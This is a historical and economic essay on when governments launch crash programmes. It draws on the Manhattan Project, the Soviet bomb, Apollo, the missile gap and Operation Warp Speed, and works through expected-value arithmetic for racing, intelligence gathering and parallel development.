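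The American case is less useful for judging the threat's role because the threat was present throughout. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. Three decisions by other leaders provide a rough test.

### Germany in 1942

German army officials reviewed their uranium research in the winter of 1941–42, once it was clear that the war would not be short. They concluded that the research could not affect the outcome and handed it to the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency. According to the historian Mark Walker, the physicist Werner Heisenberg then told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium were explosives of unimaginable power, but did not promise a weapon in time to help Germany win. He argued that research should continue because the Americans were probably doing the same. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, supported the project only as research.

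The scientists therefore had access to senior officials, and Germany was in a desperate war and could pay for a huge weapons programme. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks and the V-2 rocket's at 2 billion. Germany seems to have lacked the estimate. The paper argues that the German scientists never understood how a bomb would work as well as Frisch and Peierls had, and that the government never asked them for an assessment on which it could base a decision.

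Walker rates the German science more highly and considers the project comparable to the American one until the summer of 1942. But he does not suggest that anyone offered Speer a bomb by a particular date at a particular price, as the MAUD Committee had offered one to the British government.

A better estimate might not have changed the 1942 decision. Popp and colleagues think Germany could have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. By 1942, the army was probably right that a bomb would come too late. The army also based its decision on how the work would affect the current war. The MAUD Committee, by contrast, had argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

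### The Soviet Union in 1945

The Soviet atomic programme was small for most of the war. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, although Soviet agents had obtained a summary of the MAUD report in 1941. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order that created the programme's organisation almost all at once.

The Soviet State Defense Committee's order (1945) put all the work under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, whose members included Kurchatov. The Special Committee had its own account at the State Bank and would decide how much money, labour and material the programme needed. The state planning agency had to set up a department to help. No other organisation could interfere in the programme or ask for information about it without special permission. Beria's committee had ten days to recommend which laboratories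 and factories it should take over.

Stalin, as head of government, could order much of what Groves had needed to negotiate for. The Soviet leaders also no longer had to rely on an estimate, because the American plutonium bomb had already worked. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (June 1946) set out work on a version of that design.

### Why proof releases money

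The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote GovAI's study, compares a government's position before 1945 to an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the winner gets the prize. No government knew how much a bomb would cost or whether it would work, and a state that spent $1 billion on a bomb that cost $2 billion would lose its money and have no bomb, so governments were reluctant to commit. Once one state had shown that a bomb could be built, its rivals could spend with much less fear of losing their money.

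Suppose that having a bomb is worth $5 billion to a state, and that the programme costs $2 billion whether or not it succeeds. Then:

*expected gain = (chance of success × value of the bomb) − cost*

If the government believes the chance of success is 20%, its expected gain is 0.2 × $5 billion − $2 billion, a loss of $1 billion, so it should refuse. If its estimate rises to 90%, the expected gain becomes 0.9 × $5 billion − $2 billion, or $2.5 billion, so it should go ahead, even though the bomb's cost and value haven't changed. The break-even point is 40%.

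The same arithmetic explains why a government might pay to study something that it would refuse to build. Suppose a $50 million study would show for certain whether the bomb will work, and there is a 20% chance that it will. The study has an expected gain of 0.2 × $3 billion − $50 million, or $550 million, because the government can stop if the study shows that the bomb won't work. The United States took roughly this approach until 1941, though on a much smaller budget.

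A small study may not settle whether a technology will work. The MAUD Committee warned that nobody could test the main principle of the atomic bomb on a small scale, because even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. The last doubts could be removed only by paying for most of a programme. The United States paid for one, and the Soviet Union learned that the bomb worked without paying for the demonstration.

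The Soviet expansion should not be put down entirely to proof that a bomb would work. A higher value for the bomb has the same effect as a higher chance of success. If the bomb in the example were worth $20 billion, a 20% chance would be enough, with an expected gain of $2 billion. This is why Conant's question about whether the bomb would be decisive mattered so much. After Hiroshima, Stalin had better evidence that a bomb would work, but he also faced a rival that had one and had used it. The war was also ending, which freed people and factories. The timing fits Ord's argument, but we can't tell from it how much of the new money was due to the proof and how much to the threat.

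The comparison with an auction is also loose. In an ordinary auction the other bidders have no reason to continue once someone has won, but a second country could still build a bomb and find it useful. The government's main difficulty was that it did not know what a bomb would cost.

### Kennedy's choice in 1961

The race to the Moon was closer to an auction, because much of the reward came from being first. But the calculation above poorly describes how the United States entered the race.

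NASA had been discussing a Moon programme since 1960, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not decide to fund it until after Yuri Gagarin made the first human spaceflight on 12 April 1961. Five days later, US-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April, President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to look for a space programme that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could win.

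In the model, a government starts with a prize of known value and asks whether it is worth the cost. Kennedy wanted to win something first, then looked for a suitable prize. One of Apollo's official goals was "preeminence in space", and it is hard to see how anyone could have valued that in dollars. A government can still compare the costs of different ways to gain prestige, but the answer will depend almost entirely on how much prestige it thinks it needs.

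Apollo fits the conditions from the American bomb programme better than it fits the arithmetic. There was a rival, the president became the advocate, and NASA already existed to spend the money. The feasibility estimate was the weakest part, because when Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May, the United States had sent only one man into space, for fifteen minutes. Still, the doubts were about engineering and time rather than basic physics.

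Gagarin's flight had shown that a person could survive in orbit, but that was far from showing that anyone could land on the Moon and return. It probably influenced Kennedy mainly by making inaction look more damaging. The Bay of Pigs had the same effect within a week, so no one can say how much each contributed.

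## How belief in a rival drives expansion

Kennedy knew what his rival had done because Moscow had announced Gagarin's flight. The Americans who pressed for an atomic bomb in 1941 and for more missiles in 1957 knew much less. Both groups had only a few facts about a secretive enemy and overestimated it, believing that an underestimate could be fatal.

### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when a measure one state takes for its own safety looks like a threat to another, which responds in kind and leaves the first no safer. This can happen even when neither wants a war, because a missile that can deter an attack can usually also carry one out, so a government that sees its neighbour building missiles cannot be sure what they are for.

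Even a defensive weapon can lead a rival to expand its arsenal. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, opposed a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that the Soviet Union would have to respond by adding offensive weapons, so a Soviet attack would be no less likely and would do about as much damage. He made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, which left Kosygin "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). That September, in a speech available as the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, McNamara spoke publicly of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" but still announced a smaller ABM system.

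A government does not have to think its rival is probably building a weapon before it decides to build one itself. Suppose that a weapon costs $2 billion and will certainly work, and that facing an armed rival without it would be as bad as losing $20 billion. The government should build if:

*chance that the rival is building × loss from facing the rival unarmed > cost of the programme*

With these numbers, the break-even chance that the rival is building is 10%. A government that puts the chance at 15% should build, even though it thinks its rival is probably not building. The rival may then notice the new factories, raise its own estimate well above 10% and start building too. Both will then have spent $2 billion, and each will be correct in believing that the other is building.

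The calculation assumes that both governments want only to be safe. The National Security Archive's documents suggest that the Americans and the Soviets each refused to accept an inferior position and also sought an advantage, so fear was probably not the only reason they kept building.

### Belfield's argument

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962 were both races against opponents who had chosen not to race. He relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force.

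In both periods, able and well-meaning people believed that a totalitarian enemy was about to get a decisive weapon. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Such people called for a crash programme, and the government could not have run one without them. But Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to rapidly build up its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

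On this view, each programme mainly made the world more dangerous sooner. Belfield suggests that the bomb came perhaps a decade early and the large missile forces about five years early. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance. These dates are guesses, and Belfield presents them as such.

Belfield's essay advises people working on artificial intelligence to check that a rival is really racing before they call for a crash programme, to be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that such a programme needs its experts' cooperation.

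### What the Allies knew about Germany

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, when there was very little evidence to support it. Many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, told Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

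Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and had started earlier. Fear of a German lead also suited him, because he wanted the American programme to go faster. Wellerstein still thinks that Compton was sincere and that such fears were reasonable up to 1942.

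Groves did not set up a dedicated intelligence group until late 1943. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a German scientific publisher and spied for them. By the end of that year they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because Heisenberg was too easy to track and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale.

In January 1944 Groves replied that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely but could not treat this conclusion as final. He wanted an explanation for reports that Germany had enough raw material, and for its scientists' early interest in the subject. Other officials were becoming less worried. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the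 past tense.

The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. The team also inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He still wanted further confirmation, and Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies seized the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

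Groves and the British had much the same evidence but disagreed about what it meant to find nothing. That depends on how likely they were to detect a programme if one existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy has a large programme. If spies would detect such a programme nine times out of ten, their failure to find one should cut the chance to 9%. If they would detect it one time in five, the chance should fall only to 44%.

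The size of the Manhattan Project should have made Groves more confident in the British conclusion, because he knew better than anyone how many people and buildings a bomb required. Wellerstein remarks that the American programme was so large and detectable that the Germans would have had to perform miracles to have a bomb in time. But Groves could still worry that they had found an easier method.

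Belfield gives three reasons for Germany's decision not to build a bomb: it would take too long, materials and workers were scarce, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Historians support the first two. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that Walker points to the time, while Wellerstein points to the size of the effort. The story about the atmosphere comes from Speer's memoirs, published more than twenty years after the war. It cannot explain why the army gave up the project, because the army did so before Heisenberg briefed Speer. There is also little basis for Belfield's statement that Hitler personally decided against a bomb in June 1942.

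### The Gaither Report and the bomber gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Eisenhower had asked the Gaither Committee, officially the Security Resources Panel, for advice on protecting civilians from nuclear attack, including whether to build fallout shelters. The committee reported to him on 7 November. More than ninety people took part, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ernest Lawrence, who had pressed for the atomic bomb in 1941, was on the advisory committee.

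The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) concluded that the best protection for civilians was to prevent a war, which meant protecting the bombers of the Strategic Air Command. The panel feared that by 1959 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most of them on the ground. It recommended keeping more bombers ready for take-off, spreading them over more airfields and building shelters for them. It also wanted to raise the planned first force of American intercontinental ballistic missiles from 80 to 600. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and the others, mainly for protecting civilians, another $25 billion. The defence budget at the time was $38 billion a year.

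The panel admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and it urged officials to collect better intelligence even at some risk. But it also wrote that it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone more optimistic. It noticed that Soviet factories had recently made few long-range bombers, and took this as a sign that the effort was going into missiles.

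Those bombers had been the subject of an earlier scare, the *bomber gap*. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and made 93 in all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need to Know* reported that by 1963 the press was publishing official statements that neither the bomber gap nor the missile gap had existed, and there was talk that the United States had overbuilt.

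The panel's analysis could have alarmed a Soviet planner. The panel noted that a surprise attack by either side's bombers might almost completely disarm the other side. Keeping American bombers on alert would have protected them without making an American first strike much more effective, but 600 ICBMs would have threatened Soviet bases just as Soviet missiles threatened American ones.

Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked the Gaither Report among the most influential documents in modern American strategic thinking, but the report's immediate effect was modest. In January 1958 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, responded by asking for further reports.

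### Forecasting missiles that nobody had seen

American intelligence agencies agreed their main judgements in joint National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency could record its disagreement in a footnote. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies said that the Soviet Union might already be running a crash programme and could have 500 ICBMs within two or at most three years of its first ten. They had chosen 500 as an "arbitrary" definition of a substantial force, and their forecast described what Soviet industry could probably do rather than a build-up anyone had seen.

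The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by declaring in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, which CIA analysts accepted as fact. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compared the forecasts with the true number of launchers, which analysts worked out from studies of the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s.

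| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Main forecast, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Air Force forecast the largest Soviet force for 1962 and 1963. It also ran the American bombers and ICBMs and stood to gain most from a build-up. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but that does not prove they were more objective, because they competed with the Air Force for money and so had a reason to doubt its figures.

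Self-interest does not fully explain how experts judge a rival's strength. In August 1959 the CIA convened a panel of missile experts, several of whom ran American missile programmes and would have benefited from a larger Soviet threat. They had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by then, but there had been only 25. They concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace rather than a crash one, although they still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

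The State Department argued for worst-case planning more openly than anyone else, although it had no missiles to build. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the department's intelligence chief put the likely Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, but he wanted the estimate to include the largest possible force, about 200, because he thought policymakers needed to allow for it. This makes sense if underestimating the enemy is much worse than overestimating it, but readers may remember the largest number and forget that it was unlikely.

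In the same estimate, the services treated missing evidence very differently. The Air Force argued that, given Soviet secrecy and poor coverage, nobody should expect to find more than a small part of the programme. The Army and Navy replied that such a huge missile needed railway lines and large fuel stores, so its launch sites would have been hard to miss. The CIA's analysts had also worried about the lack of evidence, and one of them, Roland Inlow, had calculated that a large force would need up to 500,000 construction workers. In 1960 a team reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range.

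Better evidence arrived slowly. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended such flights over the country. In August Corona, a secret satellite programme, returned its first successful photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said the following spring that the missile gap was a hoax. The June 1961 estimate mentioned similar reports in a footnote but still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

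Satellite photographs taken that summer led to a much larger revision. In September the agencies agreed on an estimate of 10 to 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented and put the figure at about 50.

No estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet ICBMs as low as four, although Belfield, following Ellsberg, says that the June estimate gave exactly that figure. Four is the number in the later reconstruction. The error does not change the main point, because even 25 launchers would have been far too few to disarm the United States. The Army and Navy could also state their doubts at length in the estimates, although Belfield says that officials sidelined those doubts. Secrecy did not protect the old figures for long, because the columnist Joseph Alsop published the September estimate's main conclusion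 in *The Washington Post* four days after it was issued.

### Was the Soviet Union racing?

Belfield is right that the Soviet Union was not trying to build a large ICBM force as fast as it could, but it was still developing and deploying missiles. Its first ICBM, the SS-6, was enormous and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and push ahead with a better missile. They had also installed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe.

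The new ICBMs soon followed. A later American intelligence estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, put the operational force at 105 to 120 launchers by October 1963. Ellsberg took the tiny force of 1961 as evidence that the Soviet Union was not bent on world conquest. It is good evidence that Soviet leaders were not planning a surprise attack in those years, but they could have been waiting for a more practical weapon.

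The United States would have built ICBMs even without the false belief in a missile gap. Before the Gaither panel reported, the country was already developing two ICBMs and a submarine-launched missile, and the panel started from an existing plan for 80 ICBMs. The belief can therefore explain only why the Americans built more missiles and built them sooner, though it is hard to say how many more. According to Gresham, General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, roughly ten times the number eventually built. Better intelligence in 1961 may have helped McNamara refuse.

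### Reasonable mistakes and opposite ones

Belief in a rival can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. One reader of Belfield's essay objected that it relied on hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the Manhattan Project. Belfield largely agrees, and calls the scientists "arguably right" to have begun. Criticism of the project applies better to what happened after the evidence changed.

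Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 missile in large numbers. This mistake was also less foolish than it now looks. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM more than a year before the United States had a fully successful test, and it kept testing. Parkinson and Potter call the assumption an analytical mistake, but say it rested on the strongest evidence the analysts had.

American intelligence had also underestimated the Soviet Union. Belfield mentions an estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took only four years after Hiroshima. In September 1961, while cutting their ICBM figures, the agencies admitted that Soviet planners wanted more medium-range missiles than the agencies had thought. The Soviet Union also overestimated its rival, expanding its biological weapons programme in the 1970s partly because it wrongly believed the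 United States was continuing its own.

Another reader complained that Belfield drew lessons from two overestimates and mentioned the underestimates only briefly. Belfield accepted that the essay could not show which mistake was more common, and said it was meant as a cautionary tale. Nobody seems to have counted properly, and doing so would be hard because a government that wrongly stays out of a race leaves fewer records than one that runs a crash programme.

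Underestimating a rival may lead officials to overestimate it later. The Gaither panel recalled that in 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, no jet engine production and only an "infant" electronics industry. By 1957 it had hydrogen bombs, jet bombers and a satellite. Officials who had watched a rival catch up much faster than they expected had some reason to guess high the next time.

The Manhattan Project helped to create the kind of rival that its founders had wrongly thought they faced. They had feared Germany, but the real race was with the Soviet Union after 1945. Stalin ordered his large atomic programme only after the Americans had used a bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on fission before then, so the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, though much more slowly.

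### What better intelligence is worth

We can use the earlier example to work out how much a government should pay to find out whether it has a rival. The weapon again costs $2 billion, and facing an armed rival without one would cost $20 billion. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is building one, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion, so it should spend the $2 billion on the weapon.

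If perfect intelligence were available in time, the government would build only when the rival was building, and its expected cost would fall to 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million. In general:

*value of perfect intelligence = chance that the rival is not building × cost of the crash programme*

Here it is 0.7 × $2 billion, or $1.4 billion. That is more than ninety times the $15 million the United States spent on the atomic bomb before September 1942.

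Real intelligence is sometimes wrong. Suppose the spies give the right answer nine times out of ten, whether or not the rival is building. If they report no programme, the chance that there is one falls from 30% to about 4.5%. This is below the 10% break-even point, so the government should hold back. Across both possible reports, its expected cost is $1.28 billion, which makes the spies worth $720 million.

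Such a report can become worthless if defeat would be catastrophic. If the loss rises from $20 billion to $200 billion, the break-even chance drops to 1%. A reassuring report still leaves a 4.5% risk, so the government will build either way. Groves reasoned in much this way in 1944. Better evidence would still have been worth something to him, because a source that was right 999 times in 1,000 would have changed the decision.

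A government that waits for certainty may lose a race that turns out to be real, so it may do better to start the programme, keep investigating the rival and stop if the rival proves imaginary. The British reached their conclusion about Germany before the Manhattan Project had spent half its wartime money; the project spent $939 million in 1944 alone. If its only purpose had been to stop Hitler, ending it even at that late stage could have saved a great deal of money.

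Money could not always buy the information quickly. In early 1960 the CIA's research division had the equivalent of only ten to twelve full-time analysts on Soviet ICBM deployment, a tiny effort beside the Gaither panel's $19 billion. They were too few and too busy to work systematically through all the evidence the agencies already held. But Inlow thought that even doubling or tripling their number would probably make little difference for a year or two. Satellites then gave analysts a new way to see Soviet territory. A document from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, quotes President Johnson as later saying of the satellites, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has."

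Accurate information about a rival does not always stop a build-up. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled finding a large missile gap in America's favour within about a month of taking office in 1961. The American missile build-up still went ahead.

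## Spending more to finish sooner

A government that believes it is in a race will often pay extra to finish sooner. In the early 1960s the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer studied American weapons projects and described three main ways to shorten them. Managers can hire more people, although each new person helps less than the last. They can start one step before the previous step has produced all its results. Or they can try several approaches at once, so that one succeeds as early as possible.

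Once a project has cut out its idle time, going faster costs more, and crash programmes operate beyond that point. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Schriever was partly right, because salaries and rent must be paid for longer on a slow project. A crash programme also needs contractors who will start work before anyone can tell them what it will cost, and first claim on scarce materials.

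### Several routes at once

*Parallel development* means pursuing several technical routes to the same goal at once, in case some fail. By spring 1942 American scientists knew three promising ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium: spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, forcing it through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets (electromagnetic separation). They could also use a nuclear reactor to make plutonium, a new element they expected to work in a bomb. Conant counted five methods because he listed graphite and heavy-water reactors separately.

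On 23 May 1942 Conant and the scientists in charge of each method recommended pursuing all the methods as fast as possible. Gosling explains that they would not drop any method because they could not identify a front-runner. The Nuclear Museum says Conant acted out of despair at the lack of consensus. When Roosevelt approved the plan in June, his one important question was whether Bush had the money.

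Choosing early would have been risky because, as Scherer notes, the methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best, but within a year the centrifuge had been dropped. The project's leaders had hoped to cut four methods to one or two by the end of 1942, but they cut only one. The Military Policy Committee (1942) told the government in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that it did not seem safe to narrow the choice further.

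The basic mathematics is simple. If there are *n* routes, each with chance *p* of working, and they succeed or fail independently, then:

*chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If four routes each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Each extra route adds less to that chance than the one before.

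Routes to the same goal are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some problem ruins every route, and that each route otherwise has a 50% chance of working. A single route still works 40% of the time, but extra routes help less, and no number of them can raise the chance of success above 80%.

| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes with a shared 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
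| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

The enrichment plants shared a risk of this kind. In November 1942 Groves asked a committee of engineers under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the project. The physicists told the committee that uranium-235 was at least 95% likely to be explosive, so there was up to a one in twenty chance that every enrichment plant would make a useless product, however well it ran.

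Plutonium gave some protection against this, but it would not work in the simplest bomb design, a gun that fired one piece of material into another. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would set off the reaction too early in a gun, making the bomb fizzle. The problem affected all the plutonium that Hanford would ever make, but not the uranium gun. Some of the scientists had already been working on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it.

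The formula also leaves out the possibility that routes which disappoint separately may be useful together. A third enrichment method, thermal diffusion, could not make weapons-grade uranium but was good at the first step. Wellerstein describes how the project ended up running its plants in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to an average of 84%.

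Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to develop and manufacture vaccines against Covid-19, also used parallel development. It backed six vaccines, two based on each of three technologies. American regulators authorised two in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. They never authorised the other two.

All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong target. It was the right one, but two of the vaccines also shared a manufacturing risk. One factory in Baltimore was making material for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, and in early 2021 its workers mixed up the ingredients and spoiled about 15 million doses.

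### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, asked how many routes to the same goal a government should pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that pursuing several in parallel makes most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which option is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. In 1961 he published an example that Scherer sets out in detail.

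An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs. Building and testing a prototype of any one of them costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests show a good design, which will take another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor one, which will take another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds one prototype, its expected cost is:

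*$10 million + 0.4 × $50 million + 0.6 × $100 million = $90 million*

Building two prototypes at once costs $10 million more at the start but lowers the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%. This reduces the expected cost to $88 million, including the second prototype, and saves seven months.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
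|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

If the air force only wants to save money, it should build two prototypes. If it would also pay $1 million to finish a month earlier, as Nelson assumed, it should build three.

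Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative: building one prototype, testing it, and trying another design only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts in a row, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months, so each month saved costs roughly $540,000. Nelson's answer still holds if each month saved is worth $1 million, as he assumed, but an air force in less of a hurry should try the designs one at a time.

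Combining simultaneous and successive attempts can be better than relying on either alone. In Scherer's later calculations for projects with a low chance of success, spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

The Manhattan Project met Nelson's first two conditions but not the third, because its prototypes were factories. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee expected the gaseous diffusion plant to cost $150 million and the plutonium plant $100 million, out of $400 million for the whole programme. Completing both plants could not save money as Nelson's second prototype did, so it made sense only if time was extremely valuable. NASA used parallel development more cheaply when it chose a way to reach the Moon, comparing the main options largely on paper before settling on one in 1962.

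### Building before the design is finished

*Concurrency* means starting construction or production before research and design are finished. In late 1942 the Manhattan Project had designed a ten-stage pilot plant for gaseous diffusion, which it expected to complete by the middle of 1943. The Military Policy Committee decided to start on the full plant, which would have 4,600 stages, without waiting for the pilot. Construction workers were on the site well before chemists had a barrier that worked.

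The plutonium programme was just as hasty. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building production reactors on 1 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction the next day. The Lewis committee wanted a pilot stage for the reactors, but Groves's draft report to the president recommended skipping it.

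Suppose that a plant costs $150 million and that waiting for the pilot would take six months. There is a 30% chance that the pilot will reveal a serious mistake. In that case the builders will have to replace half the plant and will have saved no time. Then:

*expected waste = 0.3 × $75 million = $22.5 million*

*expected time saved = 0.7 × 6 months = 4.2 months*

Starting early costs a little over $5 million for each month saved. By GovAI's figures, the United States was spending around $6 billion a month on the war, so even a small chance of ending it sooner could justify the waste, though the same spending might be a poor bargain in peacetime. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, notes that many people in defence procurement argue that concurrency leads to cost growth.

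NASA saved time on the Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon landings, by combining tests. Wernher von Braun's engineers were used to flying a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding real ones in later flights. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered *all-up testing*, in which every stage would be real from the first flight. NASA would need far fewer launches if everything worked, but if the rocket failed, engineers might lose all three stages and struggle to find the cause.

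The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently. Two of its engines shut down early, and another failed to restart in orbit. NASA's engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground. The third Saturn V took astronauts around the Moon that December, and the sixth carried Apollo 11. The method worked, but NASA had also spent heavily on ground tests of engines and stages, so the first flight was less risky than it sounds.

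Vaccine companies normally delay manufacturing because it is expensive and most candidates fail, which would leave their factories useless. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to prepare factories and make doses while the large trials were still running. If a trial failed, the government would throw the doses away. Starting production early did not weaken the trials, and the first Americans outside them received a vaccine within days of its authorisation in December 2020.

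The gain was still smaller than the government had hoped. It had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Even with funding, factories took time to reach full production.

### Going to the front of the queue

Wartime priority ratings determined who got steel first but did not increase the supply, so every order that moved up the queue pushed another one back. The system worked only as long as few orders had a high rating. By 1942 American officials had handed out so many top ratings that they had to create the AA series above them. This helps explain why Groves's power to use the AAA rating for particular orders was so valuable.

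The Military Policy Committee considered priority as important as money. In December 1942 it thought there was a good chance of producing bombs by the first half of 1945 if the project had the highest priorities. Without them it would not predict a date, and it warned that delays might make the project useless for the war. Giving the project priority took resources from other army work. Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 the project used more than half of the army's construction labour and steel.

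Even a high priority did not always secure the necessary materials. The electromagnetic plant needed huge magnets, which engineers would normally have wound with copper. Copper was very scarce, so the army borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and used that instead.

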